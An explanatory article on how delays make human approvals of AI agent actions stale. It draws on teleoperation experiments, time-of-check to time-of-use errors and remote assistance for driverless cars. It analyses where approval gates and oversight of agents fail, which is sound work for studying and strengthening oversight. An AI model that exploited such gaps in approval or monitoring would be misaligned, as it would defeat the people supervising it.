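# Stale context and latency in human supervision of fast agents

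## Where the delay between an agent and its supervisor comes from

People supervise AI agents largely by approving or rejecting proposed actions. An agent here is a program that uses a language model to choose actions and carry them out with software tools. It prepares an action, sends a person a description of it, and goes ahead if the person agrees. The person judges a record of an earlier situation, and the decision takes effect later still. Engineers faced the same problem in remote-controlled machines and computer security long before language models existed.

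Suppose an agent handles refunds for an online shop. A customer reports that a $120 order arrived broken. The agent reads the order record, finds no earlier refund, and asks an employee to approve the payment. While the employee reads the request, a colleague on the phone with the same customer refunds the order by hand. The employee then approves the request and the shop pays twice, even though every fact on the screen was true when the agent collected it and the employee applied the rules correctly.

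The employee saw a *snapshot*, a record of the agent's state and surroundings at one moment. *Snapshot age* is the time from that moment until the decision takes effect. The employee's answer became a *stale approval* because the agent carried it out after something the answer depended on had changed. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng, 2026) uses the term for an approval that was correct when the agent requested it but invalid by the time the review ended. Its examples of facts that can change in between include refund history and an order's reimbursement status. In computer security, the general pattern is called a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) error, in which a program checks a condition, the condition changes, and the program acts as if it still held.

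An approval can become outdated even if the record under review does not change. In Peng's example, a team has spent 9 credits of its daily limit of 10. A transfer of 1 credit goes to a person for approval. While it waits, a second transfer of 1 credit goes through from a different account, so a reviewer watching only the first account would see no change. If the first transfer then proceeds on the old approval, the team will have spent 11 credits.

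### Old pictures, incomplete pictures and wrong judgments

A bad approval can also come from a snapshot that was incomplete from the start, or from misjudging a good one. In the refund case, the snapshot is old if the colleague's refund arrives after it was taken. It is incomplete if the customer had already received three refunds that month and the request left them out. The judgment is mistaken if the request showed all three but the employee overlooked the rule that a fourth needs a manager.

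*Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) uses an insurance example to distinguish incomplete information from outdated information. Software finds three departures from the underwriting guidelines in an application for commercial property cover. The agent condenses them into "one material issue", so its summary is incomplete from the start, and recommends issuing the policy. A senior underwriter later reviews the three separately and gives a valid approval, which goes out of date when an inspector reports a fourth departure before the policy takes effect.

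The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A faster connection or a last-second check of the account does not help when a request omits the customer's history, because refreshing a summary does not restore what it left out. Neither helps a reviewer who misreads the rules. The controller that Bhadane and colleagues specify can detect a new fact in the log or a summary that contradicts the recorded facts, but it cannot establish whether a well-supported assessment is right, and it passes that question to a person.

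### The delay chain

Snapshot age builds up in six steps.

1. **Capture.** The agent reads the order, the customer's history and the refund rules. These reads happen one after another, so the cautious way to count is from the earliest. An agent that reads the order and then reasons for three minutes before it asks has already added three minutes.
2. **Transmission.** The request travels to the review system and appears on a screen. In the worked example, capture and display together take 20 s.
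3. **Waiting for a reviewer.** The request sits unopened for 90 s. This part grows quickly when requests arrive almost as fast as reviewers can clear them.
4. **Reading and deciding.** The employee takes 30 s.
5. **Return of the decision.** The answer takes 10 s to get back to the agent.
6. **Execution.** Here the refund goes out at once and adds nothing. A shop that sends its payments in a nightly batch would add hours.

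The total delay is 150 s, of which the employee notices 30. People who time only the review will therefore underestimate the age of what they approve, and people who stop timing at the click will miss whatever happens afterwards. Bhadane and colleagues describe an insurance claim in which the problem arises entirely between approval and payment. An agent may approve payouts below $5,000 without senior review and approves one of $4,800. Before the payment goes out, a revised estimate raises the loss to $7,200.

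Communications engineers have measured something close to snapshot age for years. *The Age of Information* (2016) defines the age of a status update as the current time minus the timestamp of the newest update received. In *Age of Information Upon Decisions*, Dong, Chen and colleagues (2018) evaluate that age only when someone makes a decision. Snapshot age keeps increasing until the decision takes effect. Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026) measure the age of an approval the same way in *Approved Too Late*, from the observation it is based on to the action.

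An old snapshot may still be accurate. *Relative Age of Information* (2019) accounts for this with a metric that treats an update as stale only once the source has generated a newer one. If nobody touches the customer's account for a week, a week-old snapshot of it is as good as a new one. A snapshot's age measures how long changes could have gone unseen, and whether that does any harm depends on what happened during that time.

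### Agents that pause and agents that keep working

An agent can wait for the reviewer's answer or carry on with other work. If the refund agent takes one action every 5 s and does not pause, it takes 30 actions during the 150 s delay. Some of those may change what the reviewer is looking at, for example by issuing refunds that use up the same daily limit.

Pausing the agent stops only its own changes, and the colleague on the telephone keeps working. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026), which studies agents in games, makes the same distinction for the time a model spends thinking. It contrasts synchronous environments, which advance only after the agent has chosen its action, with real-time environments, which advance at a fixed interval and register an empty action if the agent has not finished. Only a synchronous environment is safe from outside changes while the agent waits for human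 approval. A shop's customer accounts are not synchronous, so they can change during the wait.

The effect of a pause also varies. *AutoPILOT* (2026) sorts games into types with a script that sends no input for a minute and records whether the player loses, the game continues without harm, or everything stops. Before relying on a pause for any agent, it is worth asking what would happen during it. Pausing a refund agent only loses time, but pausing an agent halfway through moving a database, when the old copy is off and the new one is not yet running, may do more damage than letting it continue.

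There is also pressure against pausing, because it is slow. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026), a survey of people who build agents, found that 68% of deployed systems run at most ten steps before a human intervenes. Ten steps at 5 s each take 50 s, so if a 150 s wait followed each time, the agent would be idle for three quarters of the time.

Some designs avoid the idle time by suspending only the action that needs approval. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a system that saves the tool call, its parameters and its risk assessment as a persistent snapshot, sends the approval request, and lets the agent work on other tasks while it waits. On approval, the system reloads the saved call and resumes from the point of suspension, which guarantees that the agent executes the call the reviewer saw, with the same parameters. However, the account may have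 changed since the snapshot was saved, and the saved risk assessment would not reflect that change.

Other users stop approving actions in advance and watch the agent instead. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks for approval of each action by default. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newer users turned on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. The agent keeps working until it is interrupted, so it has usually moved on from whatever prompted the interruption.

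### The chance that a snapshot is out of date

How often will 150 s be too long? Suppose that relevant changes, meaning changes to anything the approval depends on, arrive at random at an average rate of λ per second. The expected number during a snapshot age of T seconds is λT, the chance of none is e^(−λT), and so

chance of at least one relevant change = 1 − e^(−λT).

If a relevant change occurs every 600 s on average, λT is 150/600, or 0.25, and the chance is 1 − e^(−0.25), about 22%. The table shows the refund request's path through the chain.

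| Stage completed | Snapshot age | Chance of a relevant change so far | Actions taken by an agent that does not pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture and display | 20 s | 3% | 4 |
| Waiting | 110 s | 17% | 22 |
| Reading and deciding | 140 s | 21% | 28 |
| Return and execution | 150 s | 22% | 30 |

Most of the risk has accumulated before the employee opens the request, so halving the reading time lowers it only from 22% to 20%. Taking a new snapshot when the employee opens the request would cut the final age to about 60 s and the risk to just under 10%.

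The chances in the table cover only outside changes. If each of the agent's own 30 actions also had an independent 1% chance of altering something the approval depends on, the chance that at least one did so would be 26%. The chance of a change from either source would then be about 42%, compared with 22% for an agent that pauses.

The formula assumes that changes are independent and happen at a constant rate. Both assumptions fail in ordinary situations. A customer who wants money back is likely to phone, write to the bank and edit the order within the same hour, so a rate measured over quiet months will be too low for the accounts that come up for review. Scheduled jobs are not random, so every approval still pending when the nightly update runs will overlap with a change.

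Averages also hide differences between cases. Suppose one account in ten changes every 60 s on average and the other nine never change. The average over all accounts is still one change per 600 s, but the chance of a change within 150 s is 92% for the busy accounts and zero for the rest, or about 9% overall. The 22% figure would be too low for the busy accounts and too high for the rest.

Measurements by Shraga and colleagues show that real curves can depart far from the formula, which assumes a constant rate. They tested five simulated systems that adjust themselves as conditions change, including a network of connected devices and a job dispatcher. They applied a rule to each proposed action at the time of the check, then applied the same rule to the same action using the state recorded several steps later. After eight steps, the verdict had changed in 5.3% of cases in one system and 48.4%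 in another. In the device network, the figure was near 48% after one step and hardly rose after that, whereas a constant rate would have taken it above 99% by step eight. In a simulated marketplace, it rose from 16.5% after one step to 32.7% after eight, compared with about 76% under a constant rate.

The two results differ partly because the formula counts any change, while the replay compares only the verdicts at the start and end of the delay, so it misses a verdict that flips and flips back. Shraga and colleagues think frequent threshold crossings could plausibly explain the flat curves, though the curves alone cannot confirm this. Their verdict changes also include refusals that would later have been approvals. Among approvals that were valid at the check, between 3.4% and 24.7% had expired eight steps later. The length of a step varies between simulators, so these figures are a poor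 guide to expiry times in seconds, but they are a reason to measure the rate of change at a system's actual delays instead of extrapolating from one short interval.

When many agents draw on one budget, even a very short delay can leave an approval out of date. Peng ran a scripted purchasing workload with a simulated approval delay of one second and half the traffic aimed at the same team and item. With Omnigent, an agent-governance toolkit, the basis for an average of 19.2 out of 20.8 approvals no longer held by the time they took effect. With Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, the average was 2.6 out of 14.2.

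### How long the delays are in practice

Good figures for the whole chain do not seem to exist. The survey by Pan and colleagues, which ran from July to October 2025, comes closest to covering deployed agents in general. Of the 53 systems with an answer on latency, 66% could allow response times of minutes or longer, and 17% had no set limit. The question asked for the maximum allowable time from request to result, so it measures how long users will tolerate waiting, not how long the agent takes or how long a human reviewer takes to answer it. The figures bear mainly on the capture part of the delay chain, because an agent allowed to work for minutes can be minutes out of date before it asks anyone anything.

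Review times are easier to find in software development, where coding agents submit pull requests, proposed changes that a project's maintainers accept or reject. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (Russo, 2026) reports that 57.7% of accepted agent pull requests in public projects were merged within six minutes. Those that drew a review or a comment took a median of 2.2 hours. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) reports median times to a decision of under an hour for OpenAI's Codex, 9 hours for Devin and 13 hours for GitHub's Copilot. These times don't measure human review alone, because bots also comment on, merge and close pull requests, and the times include any rounds of revision.

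Still, 2.2 hours is more than fifty times the 150 s in the refund example. With one relevant change every ten minutes, a snapshot that old would almost certainly be out of date. With one change a day, the chance of it being out of date would be about 9%.

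## Steering a remote machine by hand through a delay

In *teleoperation*, a person directly controls the movements of a distant machine. The operator works from an old picture, with delays ranging from a fraction of a second to several seconds. Researchers began studying these delays in the early 1960s, with work in space in mind. Distance accounts for only part of the delay. *Teleoperation With Time Delay* (Penin and Matsumoto, 2002) puts the minimum round trip of a signal at 0.4 s for a low orbit and 3 s for the moon, but gives 5 to 7 s as typical for robots in Earth orbit, mainly because relay stations have to process the data.

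### Why continuous correction overshoots

Suppose an operator has to move a robot's gripper 10 cm to the right, onto a block. Once a second the operator looks at the screen and moves the gripper by half the distance that seems to remain. With a live picture the gripper goes to 5 cm, then 7.5, then 8.75, and closes in on the block without passing it. With a picture that is 2 s old, the same rule produces this:

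| Time | Gripper's real position | Position on the screen | Operator's next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 cm | 0 cm | 5 cm right |
| 1 s | 5 cm | 0 cm | 5 cm right |
| 2 s | 10 cm | 0 cm | 5 cm right |
| 3 s | 15 cm | 5 cm | 2.5 cm right |
| 4 s | 17.5 cm | 10 cm | none |
| 5 s | 17.5 cm | 15 cm | 2.5 cm left |
| 6 s | 15 cm | 17.5 cm | 3.75 cm left |
| 7 s | 11.25 cm | 17.5 cm | 3.75 cm left |
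| 8 s | 7.5 cm | 15 cm | 2.5 cm left |

After 2 s the gripper is over the block, but the screen still shows it at its starting position, so the operator keeps moving it right. On the way back, the gripper has already passed the block again at 8 s, but the operator sees it 5 cm too far to the right and moves it further left.

In this case the swings slowly die out. If the operator tried to close the whole gap every second, the gripper would run to 30 cm, swing back past the start to 30 cm on the other side, and then swing further each time. A cautious operator who closed only a tenth of the gap each second would never overshoot, but after 10 s the gripper would have reached only 7.4 cm.

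Penin and Matsumoto explain the instability by comparing the delay with the time one full swing takes. If a machine drifts left, right and left again every 4 s and the delay is 2 s, the push meant to correct a leftward error arrives when the machine is already off to the right, and sends it further right. Strong corrections then enlarge the swing they should damp. Slowing down helps because a 2 s delay does little harm to a movement that takes 40 s. *Performance constraints and compensation for teleoperation with delay* proposes slowing the operator with a hand controller that pushes back against the hand.

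### Moving, then waiting

Operators tend to adopt a *move-and-wait* strategy, which works better than moving slowly all the time. In *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, Sheridan and Ferrell (1963) had people grasp a small block with a simple manipulator under delays of 0, 1.0, 2.1 and 3.2 s, with a clear view of the remote gripper. Participants made a movement, stopped until its result appeared on the screen, and only then made the next one, so the task took longer as the delay grew. In *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, Ferrell (1965) found that most operators adopted this strategy spontaneously in both simple and complex tasks. According to McCandlish (1967), in *A Computer Simulation Experiment of Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation*, people had previously supposed that a transmission delay would make such work impossible.

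The strategy works because, by the end of the wait, the picture shows the gripper's current position. An operator who moves the gripper 9 cm and then keeps still for 2 s sees it at 9 cm, its actual position. The picture is as old as before, but the gripper hasn't moved since the camera took it.

McCandlish's own experiment fits this explanation. Operators steered a pair of simulated fingers to pick up a block and put it in a hole, sometimes with only an intermittent view. The interruptions did not seem to impair their performance, and McCandlish concluded that several operators might share one video channel. The task was simple and the block stayed where the operator left it, so an occasional look was enough.

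### What each wait costs

Move-and-wait also makes the cost of delay predictable. Ferrell could estimate how long a task would take with a delay from measurements he made without one. The ingredients are the time the task takes with no delay, the number of separate moves it needs, the delay itself and a short reaction time, which Sheridan and Ferrell set at 0.2 s. A simple estimate built from them is

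time with delay ≈ time without delay + number of waits × (delay + reaction time).

A task that takes 6 s without delay and needs 14 waits will take about 6 + 14 × 3.7, or 58 s, with a delay of 3.5 s. If the delay fell to 1 s, the estimate would be 23 s. With the original delay but half as many waits, it would be 32 s. An engineer who can't shorten the delay can still save a lot of time by letting the operator do more with each move.

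More precise work requires more waits. Ferrell measured the difficulty of a movement as the logarithm of the ratio between the distance to travel and the error allowed at the end. In base 2, a 16 cm movement that must end within 1 cm of the target has a difficulty of 4, and reducing the allowed error to half a centimetre raises the difficulty to 5. Both the number of waits and the completion time rose linearly with this index.

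Ferrell's manipulator could only move in a plane and grasp. Black (1970), in *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, tested whether Ferrell's results held for an arm that could move and turn in every direction. Three students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology stacked blocks, moved a peg from one hole to another, and fitted a plate with a hole over a peg. Each task had an easier and a harder version, with objects of different sizes. Black produced the delay by running one videotape through two recorders. The first recorded the camera's picture, and the second played it back 3.5 s later, after the tape had travelled the 26 inches between them.

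All three students moved and waited, although Black had not told them to and they did not know the earlier studies. Across 360 trials, half with the delay, the tasks took roughly ten times as long with the delay as without it. Completion time rose linearly with the number of waits, and each wait added slightly more than the 3.5 s delay, as the estimate above assumes. Black ended and repeated any trial in which a wrong move upset the task, so the times cover only successful attempts.

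The delay slowed the final positioning most. Black timed how long the students took to grasp the object, carry it, and place it. Under delay, placing took a larger share of the total time and carrying took a smaller one, because a large move through empty space needs few checks. In the plate task, a tighter hole slowed the students significantly when the picture was delayed, but made no clear difference when it was live. The peg task did not show this pattern. Black suspected that poor depth perception on the television screen had obscured the effect, but three participants are too few to tell whether that was the reason.

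With live video, the students judged depth by moving the object quickly back and forth around its destination and watching what happened. A 3.5 s delay made this impossible. They also could not feel what the arm touched. Sometimes they pressed the gripper so hard against the table that it could not move sideways, and they went through several rounds of moving and waiting before they noticed.

### When the operator cannot wait

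In some tasks, the operator cannot set the pace. In *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency*, Korte, Nair and colleagues (2014) imposed a pace to see how people manage without pausing. Participants used a hand-held input device to steer the tip of a robot arm through eight small gates arranged in a square. The researchers added delays of 0 to 2.5 s and measured completion time, path length and distance from the ideal line.

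When participants could choose their own speed, they began to alternate between moving and pausing once the added delay exceeded 1.5 s. This took longer but preserved their accuracy. In the last round, Korte and colleagues allowed 90 s for the whole course and used beeps and an on-screen signal to tell participants when to pass each gate. The error kept growing with the delay, and some participants could not finish in time. The researchers concluded that the threshold lies between 1.5 and 2.0 s.

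Only twelve men took part in the paced round, and the differences in error between delays were not statistically significant for the whole group, only for those with earlier experience of remote control or three-dimensional video games. The published threshold also leaves out the video link's own delay of 0.25 to 0.5 s, so an added delay of 1.5 s was really about 1.75 to 2 s from the camera to the operator's command.

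At shorter delays, people may not find any useful strategy. Rakita, Mutlu and Gleicher (2020), in *Effects of Onset Latency and Robot Speed Delays on Mimicry-Control Teleoperation*, studied a robot arm that copies the movements of the operator's own arm. Participants tidied away toy blocks, stirred in a cake pan and traced handwriting. In some trials, the robot started moving 250, 500 or 750 ms after the operator did. In others, it started promptly but moved more slowly, with the slowness matched to the same three delays. Participants quickly learned to work with the slow robot but did not learn to overcome the late start.

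Participants stood behind the robot and saw it directly, so their view was current in every trial and only the commands were late. A live view does not help much if the machine is still carrying out the operator's command from half a second ago. A slow robot at least shows immediately which way it is going, which may be why participants could adapt to it.

### What the 300 ms limit means

Penin and Matsumoto report experiments by Ferrell and co-workers in which people could not keep hand and eye coordinated during continuous control, even with a delay of only 300 ms. Black's students stacked blocks with a delay more than ten times as long by stopping between moves. Discussions of remote control often cite 300 ms as the longest delay an operator can tolerate, but smooth steering has already failed at that delay, and the work can often continue in a different way. Shorter delays are not necessarily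 harmless, since coordination may begin to suffer before it breaks down.

People notice delays long before they lose control. Rank, Shi and colleagues (2010), in *Perception of Delay in Haptic Telepresence Systems*, cite earlier work which found that people detect a lag between hand and picture at 30 to 40 ms. In their own experiment, participants moved a handle against a simulated spring and said whether the force felt late. The average detection threshold was between 36 and 47 ms, and was lower when the movements were faster or larger.

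Remote surgery offers a check on the 300 ms figure. In 2001, a team in New York removed the gallbladder of a patient in Strasbourg with a delay of 155 ms. In earlier tests on a pig, the surgeons had judged 330 ms to be the safe limit, but Korte and colleagues point out that no statistical data on performance supported that judgment. Surgeons in Canada later completed practice tasks at 500 ms, but took longer and made more errors. They then operated on 22 patients at about 140 ms without major complications during surgery. These operations are reassuring about delays near 150 ms, but they can't show at what delay surgery becomes dangerous, because nobody operated on patients at the longer delays.

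Practice can also hide the effect of delay. Korte and colleagues describe an experiment by Rayman and co-workers in which eight people used a surgical robot to handle small objects and a needle. When the delay rose step by step from 0 to 600 ms, average task times did not change significantly. When the delays were in random order, the tasks took longer. Participants in the first version had gained experience by the time they reached the long delays, so a delay limit based on that version would probably be too generous.

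A car at 50 km/h travels about 4 m during a 300 ms delay, and at 110 km/h it travels about 9 m. Whether that distance matters depends on how far away the next obstacle is and what it is doing. A single limit in milliseconds leaves out both, so it makes more sense to ask how far the vehicle and everything around it can move before a command takes effect.

### Drawing the machine where it should be now

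A *predictive display* spares the operator some of the waiting. A computer receives the same commands as the remote machine, uses a model to work out where they should have taken it, and immediately draws that position on the screen. *Review of Teleoperator Research* describes a version that shows delayed video with a line drawing of the manipulator's present position. The operator can steer the drawing while the real machine follows.

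In *The Effects of Predictive Displays on Performance in Driving Tasks*, Matheson, Donmez and colleagues tested two predictive displays with a real rover. The video was delayed by 3 s, about what an operator on Earth would face with a rover on the moon. Twelve students drove through an obstacle course that they could see only through the rover's camera. One display marked the rover's estimated current position on the delayed picture with a green outline. The other cropped and stretched the delayed picture to imitate the view from that position.

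Both displays made the students faster, closing at least half of the gap between their median times with delayed and live video. The students always did the live condition last, when they had the most practice, so the gap may be somewhat exaggerated. Neither display helped them keep a better distance from the obstacles than they did with plain delayed video. Matheson and colleagues also cite an experiment by Noyes and Sheridan in which a predictive display cut the time for simple manipulation tasks by more than 70%.

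Predictive displays have also worked at longer delays. *Telerobotics*, by Niemeyer, Preusche and colleagues, describes ROTEX, a German robot that flew on the Space Shuttle in 1993. Operators on the ground used predictive displays to control it through a delay of 6 to 7 s, and sensors let the robot make small adjustments itself.

The drawing's accuracy depends on the model behind it. Both rover displays assumed that the ground was flat and that the rover followed its commands exactly. Matheson and colleagues argue that the errors stay small because every new video picture restarts the prediction, so a mistake can grow for only 3 s. A small error can matter more for a robot arm that touches things. Penin and Matsumoto warn that if the model puts a surface in the wrong place, the arm may miss it or press against it with great force. They also describe a dilemma, since a model good enough to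 predict everything would be good enough to program the task in advance, and nobody would need to steer.

One way to depend less on a perfect prediction is to make the machine follow the vehicle drawn on the screen. In *Model Following Control Strategies and Human Interface Techniques*, Hall had 18 people steer a simulated underwater vehicle through an obstacle course. The operator moved an idealised vehicle on the screen, and a controller on board the simulated vehicle steered it along the same path. This made people faster and more accurate when there was a delay, even if the controller's model was inaccurate. Without a delay, it made them slower and less accurate, so this kind of display is worth having only when there is a delay. Hall found some evidence that people without a delay were confused by the differences between the idealised vehicle and the actual one.

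These displays predict the machine's own movements but not independent changes in its surroundings. At 20 km/h, the top speed that Matheson and colleagues considered, a rover covers nearly 17 m in 3 s. If a rock rolls into its path during that time, the green outline will pass over ground that looks clear because it was clear when the camera took the picture. The obstacles on the test course stood still unless the rover hit them, so we can't infer from the measured gains how the displays would perform among pedestrians or other vehicles.

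### When waiting is safe

Move-and-wait is also safe only if nothing, including the operator, moves during the wait. Black's students found it hard to hold the control steady for 3.5 s, and even their breathing could shift it enough to spoil a precise alignment. Black recommended a brake to lock the arm while the operator waited, but a brake stops only the arm. If the arm is pouring water into a glass, the water keeps running while the operator waits to see how full the glass is.

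An AI agent that asks for approval before every action is also moving and waiting. For a coding agent that works alone on a private copy of a program, this is much like stacking blocks, because the files don't change while the reviewer reads. A late answer does little more than delay the work. The refund agent's accounts, however, can change while it waits for approval.

In that setting, every additional move adds risk as well as time. Suppose a task needs ten approvals in a row, each based on a new snapshot, with the 150 s delay and 22% risk from the refund example. The delays add up to 25 minutes, and the chance that at least one of the ten actions rests on facts that have changed is about 92%. Smaller steps would limit the damage from each mistake, but if each step needed its own approval, there would be more chances for the facts to change before the task was finished.

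## Supervising a remote machine through goals and advice

An operator who can send a goal instead of a movement waits less often. In *supervisory control*, a person tells the machine what to achieve, or gives it advice, and the machine makes the fast corrections on site with its own sensors. The operator of a distant gripper, for example, would send "pick up the block" instead of "5 cm to the right". The gripper's computer would then measure the remaining distance many times a second. Because these readings would be current, the gripper would stop over the block whether the operator's picture was 2 s or 20 s old.

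The operator waits out the delay once per goal. In the earlier example, 14 waits at a delay of 3.5 s stretched a 6 s task to about 58 s. If the operator could divide the same task into three goals, it would take about 17 s. That figure assumes that the machine works as fast as a person with a live picture, an assumption that early experiments did not support.

### Calling automatic programs in sequence

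According to McCandlish, in 1961 H. A. Ernst built a computer-controlled hand at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that stacked blocks and put them into a box. If someone moved the box, the machine searched for it. A few years later, also at MIT, McCandlish tested how people would work with such programs if they could choose when to start each one and steer manually in between.

Operators again used the simulated fingers to put the block in the hole, but could now use switches to start three programs. One closed the fingers on the block and lifted it. Another moved the block sideways in steps, lowering it each time, until it sank into a hole. The third set the block down, opened the fingers and raised them clear. The programs used simulated sensors for touch, load and speed. While a program was running, the operator's hand controls had no effect, but the operator could switch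 the program off at any time.

Two engineering students did the task with all three programs, without the lifting program, and with no programs at all. McCandlish counted every change of a control as a command and used the number of commands to measure how much attention the task demanded. The students had to use as few commands as possible but did not have to hurry. The table shows their averages for successful runs.

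| Delay | Programs available | Commands, student D.B. | Commands, student K.C. | Time, D.B. | Time, K.C. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 20.0 | 22.0 | 90 s | 91 s |
| None | All three | 18.7 | 17.1 | 140 s | 129 s |
| 12.8 s | None | 32.2 | 24.2 | 260 s | 230 s |
| 12.8 s | All but lifting | 27.1 | 18.4 | 236 s | 228 s |
| 12.8 s | All three | 20.5 | 16.4 | 207 s | 286 s |

With the long delay, the three programs cut the number of commands by about a third. Both students found the task much easier and seemed less strained, but one became faster and the other slower. The faster student's gain may have come from practice, because when D.B. later repeated the task without any programs, the average time was 210 s, almost the same as with all three. Without a delay, the programs made both students 40 to 55% slower, which irritated them.

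McCandlish had thought the programs might save time by removing many of the waits, but the students still waited to see whether each program had worked. The programs themselves were also slow, because they stopped the block before each new step and the block was heavy enough to drift for several seconds. Nobody had asked the students to be quick, so their times are weak evidence about how fast supervisory control can be.

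The students also had to learn to use the programs. At first they thought they only had to press switches, but they still had to judge distances and times, though less precisely than before. McCandlish concluded that supervisory control needs more training than direct control. The students also wanted an occasional picture while a program was running, to check that it was doing what they intended.

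A later experiment at NASA found a clearer advantage. In *Towards Supervising Remote Dexterous Robots Across Time Delay*, Hambuchen, Bluethmann and colleagues had an operator grasp a fixed handrail with Robonaut, a robot with human-like arms and hands. Steering by hand took 25 s with a live picture and 48 s with a round-trip delay of 2 s. The robot took 35 s when it grasped the rail by itself. Its peak force was 28 newtons, compared with 137 for the operator working through the delay.

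The operator relied only on the picture, whereas the robot measured the force at its arm and gave way when it met resistance. Automatic control is therefore well suited to contact work through a delay. With a live picture, the operator was still faster, as McCandlish's students had been.

### What the machine has to check for itself

A goal guides a machine for longer than a single movement does. An operator who moves and waits bases each movement on a picture that is a few seconds old. If the machine works on one goal for a minute, the picture the operator used to choose that goal is more than a minute old by the end, and the machine has to respond to any changes in the meantime.

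Sensors can often show whether a goal is still possible, but they reveal much less about whether anyone still wants it. Ernst's machine, for example, could look for a box that someone had moved. If the person had moved the box because the blocks no longer belonged in it, the machine would still find it and fill it.

A program also tests only what its designer thought of. McCandlish's hole-finding program stopped once the block had sunk below the level at which it first touched the ground. Either of the two holes on the screen could have satisfied that test, so the operator had to start the search in the right place.

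Goals can also become outdated before the machine starts on them. In Hambuchen and colleagues' full system, the supervisor wore a headset and reached for a virtual handrail, and software predicted which rail the supervisor meant and sent that goal to Robonaut. Robonaut stored the goals in a queue, so the supervisor could work ahead. It looked for the rail with its own cameras before reaching, and its program ended in an error if a grasp was impossible. Hambuchen and colleagues expected that if an object was not where the plan had placed it, the supervisor would usually have to do much of the replanning.

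Trials of the whole system used round-trip delays of 2, 5, 7 and 10 s, with three trials at each delay. The delay had no visible effect on how long the supervisor took. In all twelve trials, though, the handrails were in their expected places, the supervisor was experienced, and nobody departed from the plan. The trials showed that supervising through goals can work despite a delay, but they did not test what happens when a goal goes out of date before it arrives.

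The supervisor's chance to correct a wrong goal depends on how long the task lasts compared with the delay. A grasp in the full system took about 25 s. With a delay of 5 s in each direction, the supervisor would see a wrong start after 5 s, and an immediate correction would arrive 10 s into the grasp. With a delay of 15 s in each direction, the correction would arrive about 5 s after the robot had finished.

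### Remote assistance for driverless vehicles

Robotaxis, or driverless taxis, are the main current example of supervisory control on public roads. The car's software steers, brakes and accelerates. When it meets something unclear, such as an unusual road closure, it can send a request to a *remote assistant*, a person in an operations centre who answers a question, approves a plan or suggests a path.

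In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies that run driverless cars, shuttles or trucks how they use remote assistants. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) says that Aurora's assistants can only give information or advice, and that the truck acts on it "only if and when" it can do so safely. The other companies described similar arrangements. In Motional's letter, for example, a car facing odd traffic controls at a pickup point stops, sends a description of the scene with a proposed plan, and waits. The assistant may approve the plan or suggest something else, such as two lane changes to get past a blockage. This is similar to how a refund agent asks an employee to approve a payment.

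Tesla is a partial exception. According to its letter, assistants can change a car's path and, as a last resort, drive it directly from a standstill at up to 10 mph. Waymo, the largest of the robotaxi operators in the group, has a tool that can move a stopped car forward at 2 mph onto the shoulder of a fast road. Waymo wrote in February 2026 that nobody had used it outside training.

### Network latency and the time to an answer

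Senator Edward J. Markey asked each company for its average and worst-case latency. Some replied in their letters and others in later correspondence, which his office summarised in *Remote Back Seat Operators*. The published figures are for one-way transmission.

| Company | Typical one-way latency | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo | 150 ms for US centres, 250 ms for centres abroad | None published |
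| Nuro | 200 ms | None published |
| Motional | 300 ms from car to assistant, 80 ms back | None published |
| Zoox | None published | 333 ms |
| Aurora | None given | None given |
| Tesla | None given | None given |

These numbers are hard to compare because Waymo gave medians, May Mobility gave a usual range from the vehicle to its centre, and only Motional reported the two directions separately. A median also leaves out the slow connections that matter most for safety, and only two companies have published a worst case.

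Markey's office argued that the differences expose serious risks and that 333 or 500 ms may be too slow for useful guidance in a dangerous situation. It cited research suggesting that a latency of 300 ms can make remote driving dangerous, but that research concerns a person who steers the car, which a remote assistant usually does not do. The office acknowledged that no research or federal standard had established what latency would make remote assistance dangerous.

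Waymo made this point too, and said that physical distance matters much less than the route data takes through the network. Its two US centres are more than 1,000 miles apart but have the same latency. Markey's office answered that Waymo's centres abroad, in the Philippines, are still two-thirds slower than its American ones. Both statements are accurate, but the difference is only a tenth of a second in each direction, while a person takes seconds to answer.

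Network latency covers only the transmission steps of the delay chain, not the wait for a free assistant or the time the assistant takes to decide. Markey had asked how long after a request a person begins to deal with it, but no company published a figure. Waymo came closest, saying in its letter that the average time from a request to the delivery of an answer, including transmission both ways, was "a matter of seconds". *Advice, not control* (2026), Waymo's public statement from the same day, gave only the network latencies and compared them to the blink of an eye.

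Suppose the whole exchange takes 5 s. At 150 ms each way, the network accounts for 0.3 s, and an assistant in the Philippines would add another 0.2 s. A cyclist at 18 km/h covers 25 m in 5 s and 1 m in the extra 0.2 s, so a faster network would do little to reduce how much the scene can change before an answer arrives. An average also doesn't reflect bad days, such as the San Francisco blackout of December 2025, when many cars needed help at once.

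Waymo's letter also states that the car continues to assess the scene while it waits, and that in the "vast majority" of cases it settles the question before the assistant has answered. Most answers would therefore come too late. This is harmless if the software discards them, but Waymo did not explain how the car recognises a reply to a question it has already settled. All seven companies also refused to disclose how often their vehicles ask for help. Without that number and the spread of answer times, outsiders can't estimate how often a vehicle acts on late advice.

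### How vehicles handle outdated advice

The companies' main protection is that the vehicle can reject a remote assistant's suggestions. Motional wrote that its car independently evaluates its surroundings at the moment of execution and does not proceed if it detects an object in the planned path, whatever the assistant suggested. May Mobility's software has to approve every suggestion and can reject, adjust or delay it. Nuro designed its system to override input that could create a safety risk.

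Zoox was the only company to mention stale information explicitly. It told Markey that even if an assistant's picture or sound is out of date, the car would not follow guidance that "conflicts with reality" or presents a safety risk. Waymo pointed to a video in which an assistant suggests a path just as a cyclist is about to enter it. The car waits for the cyclist to pass, then continues.

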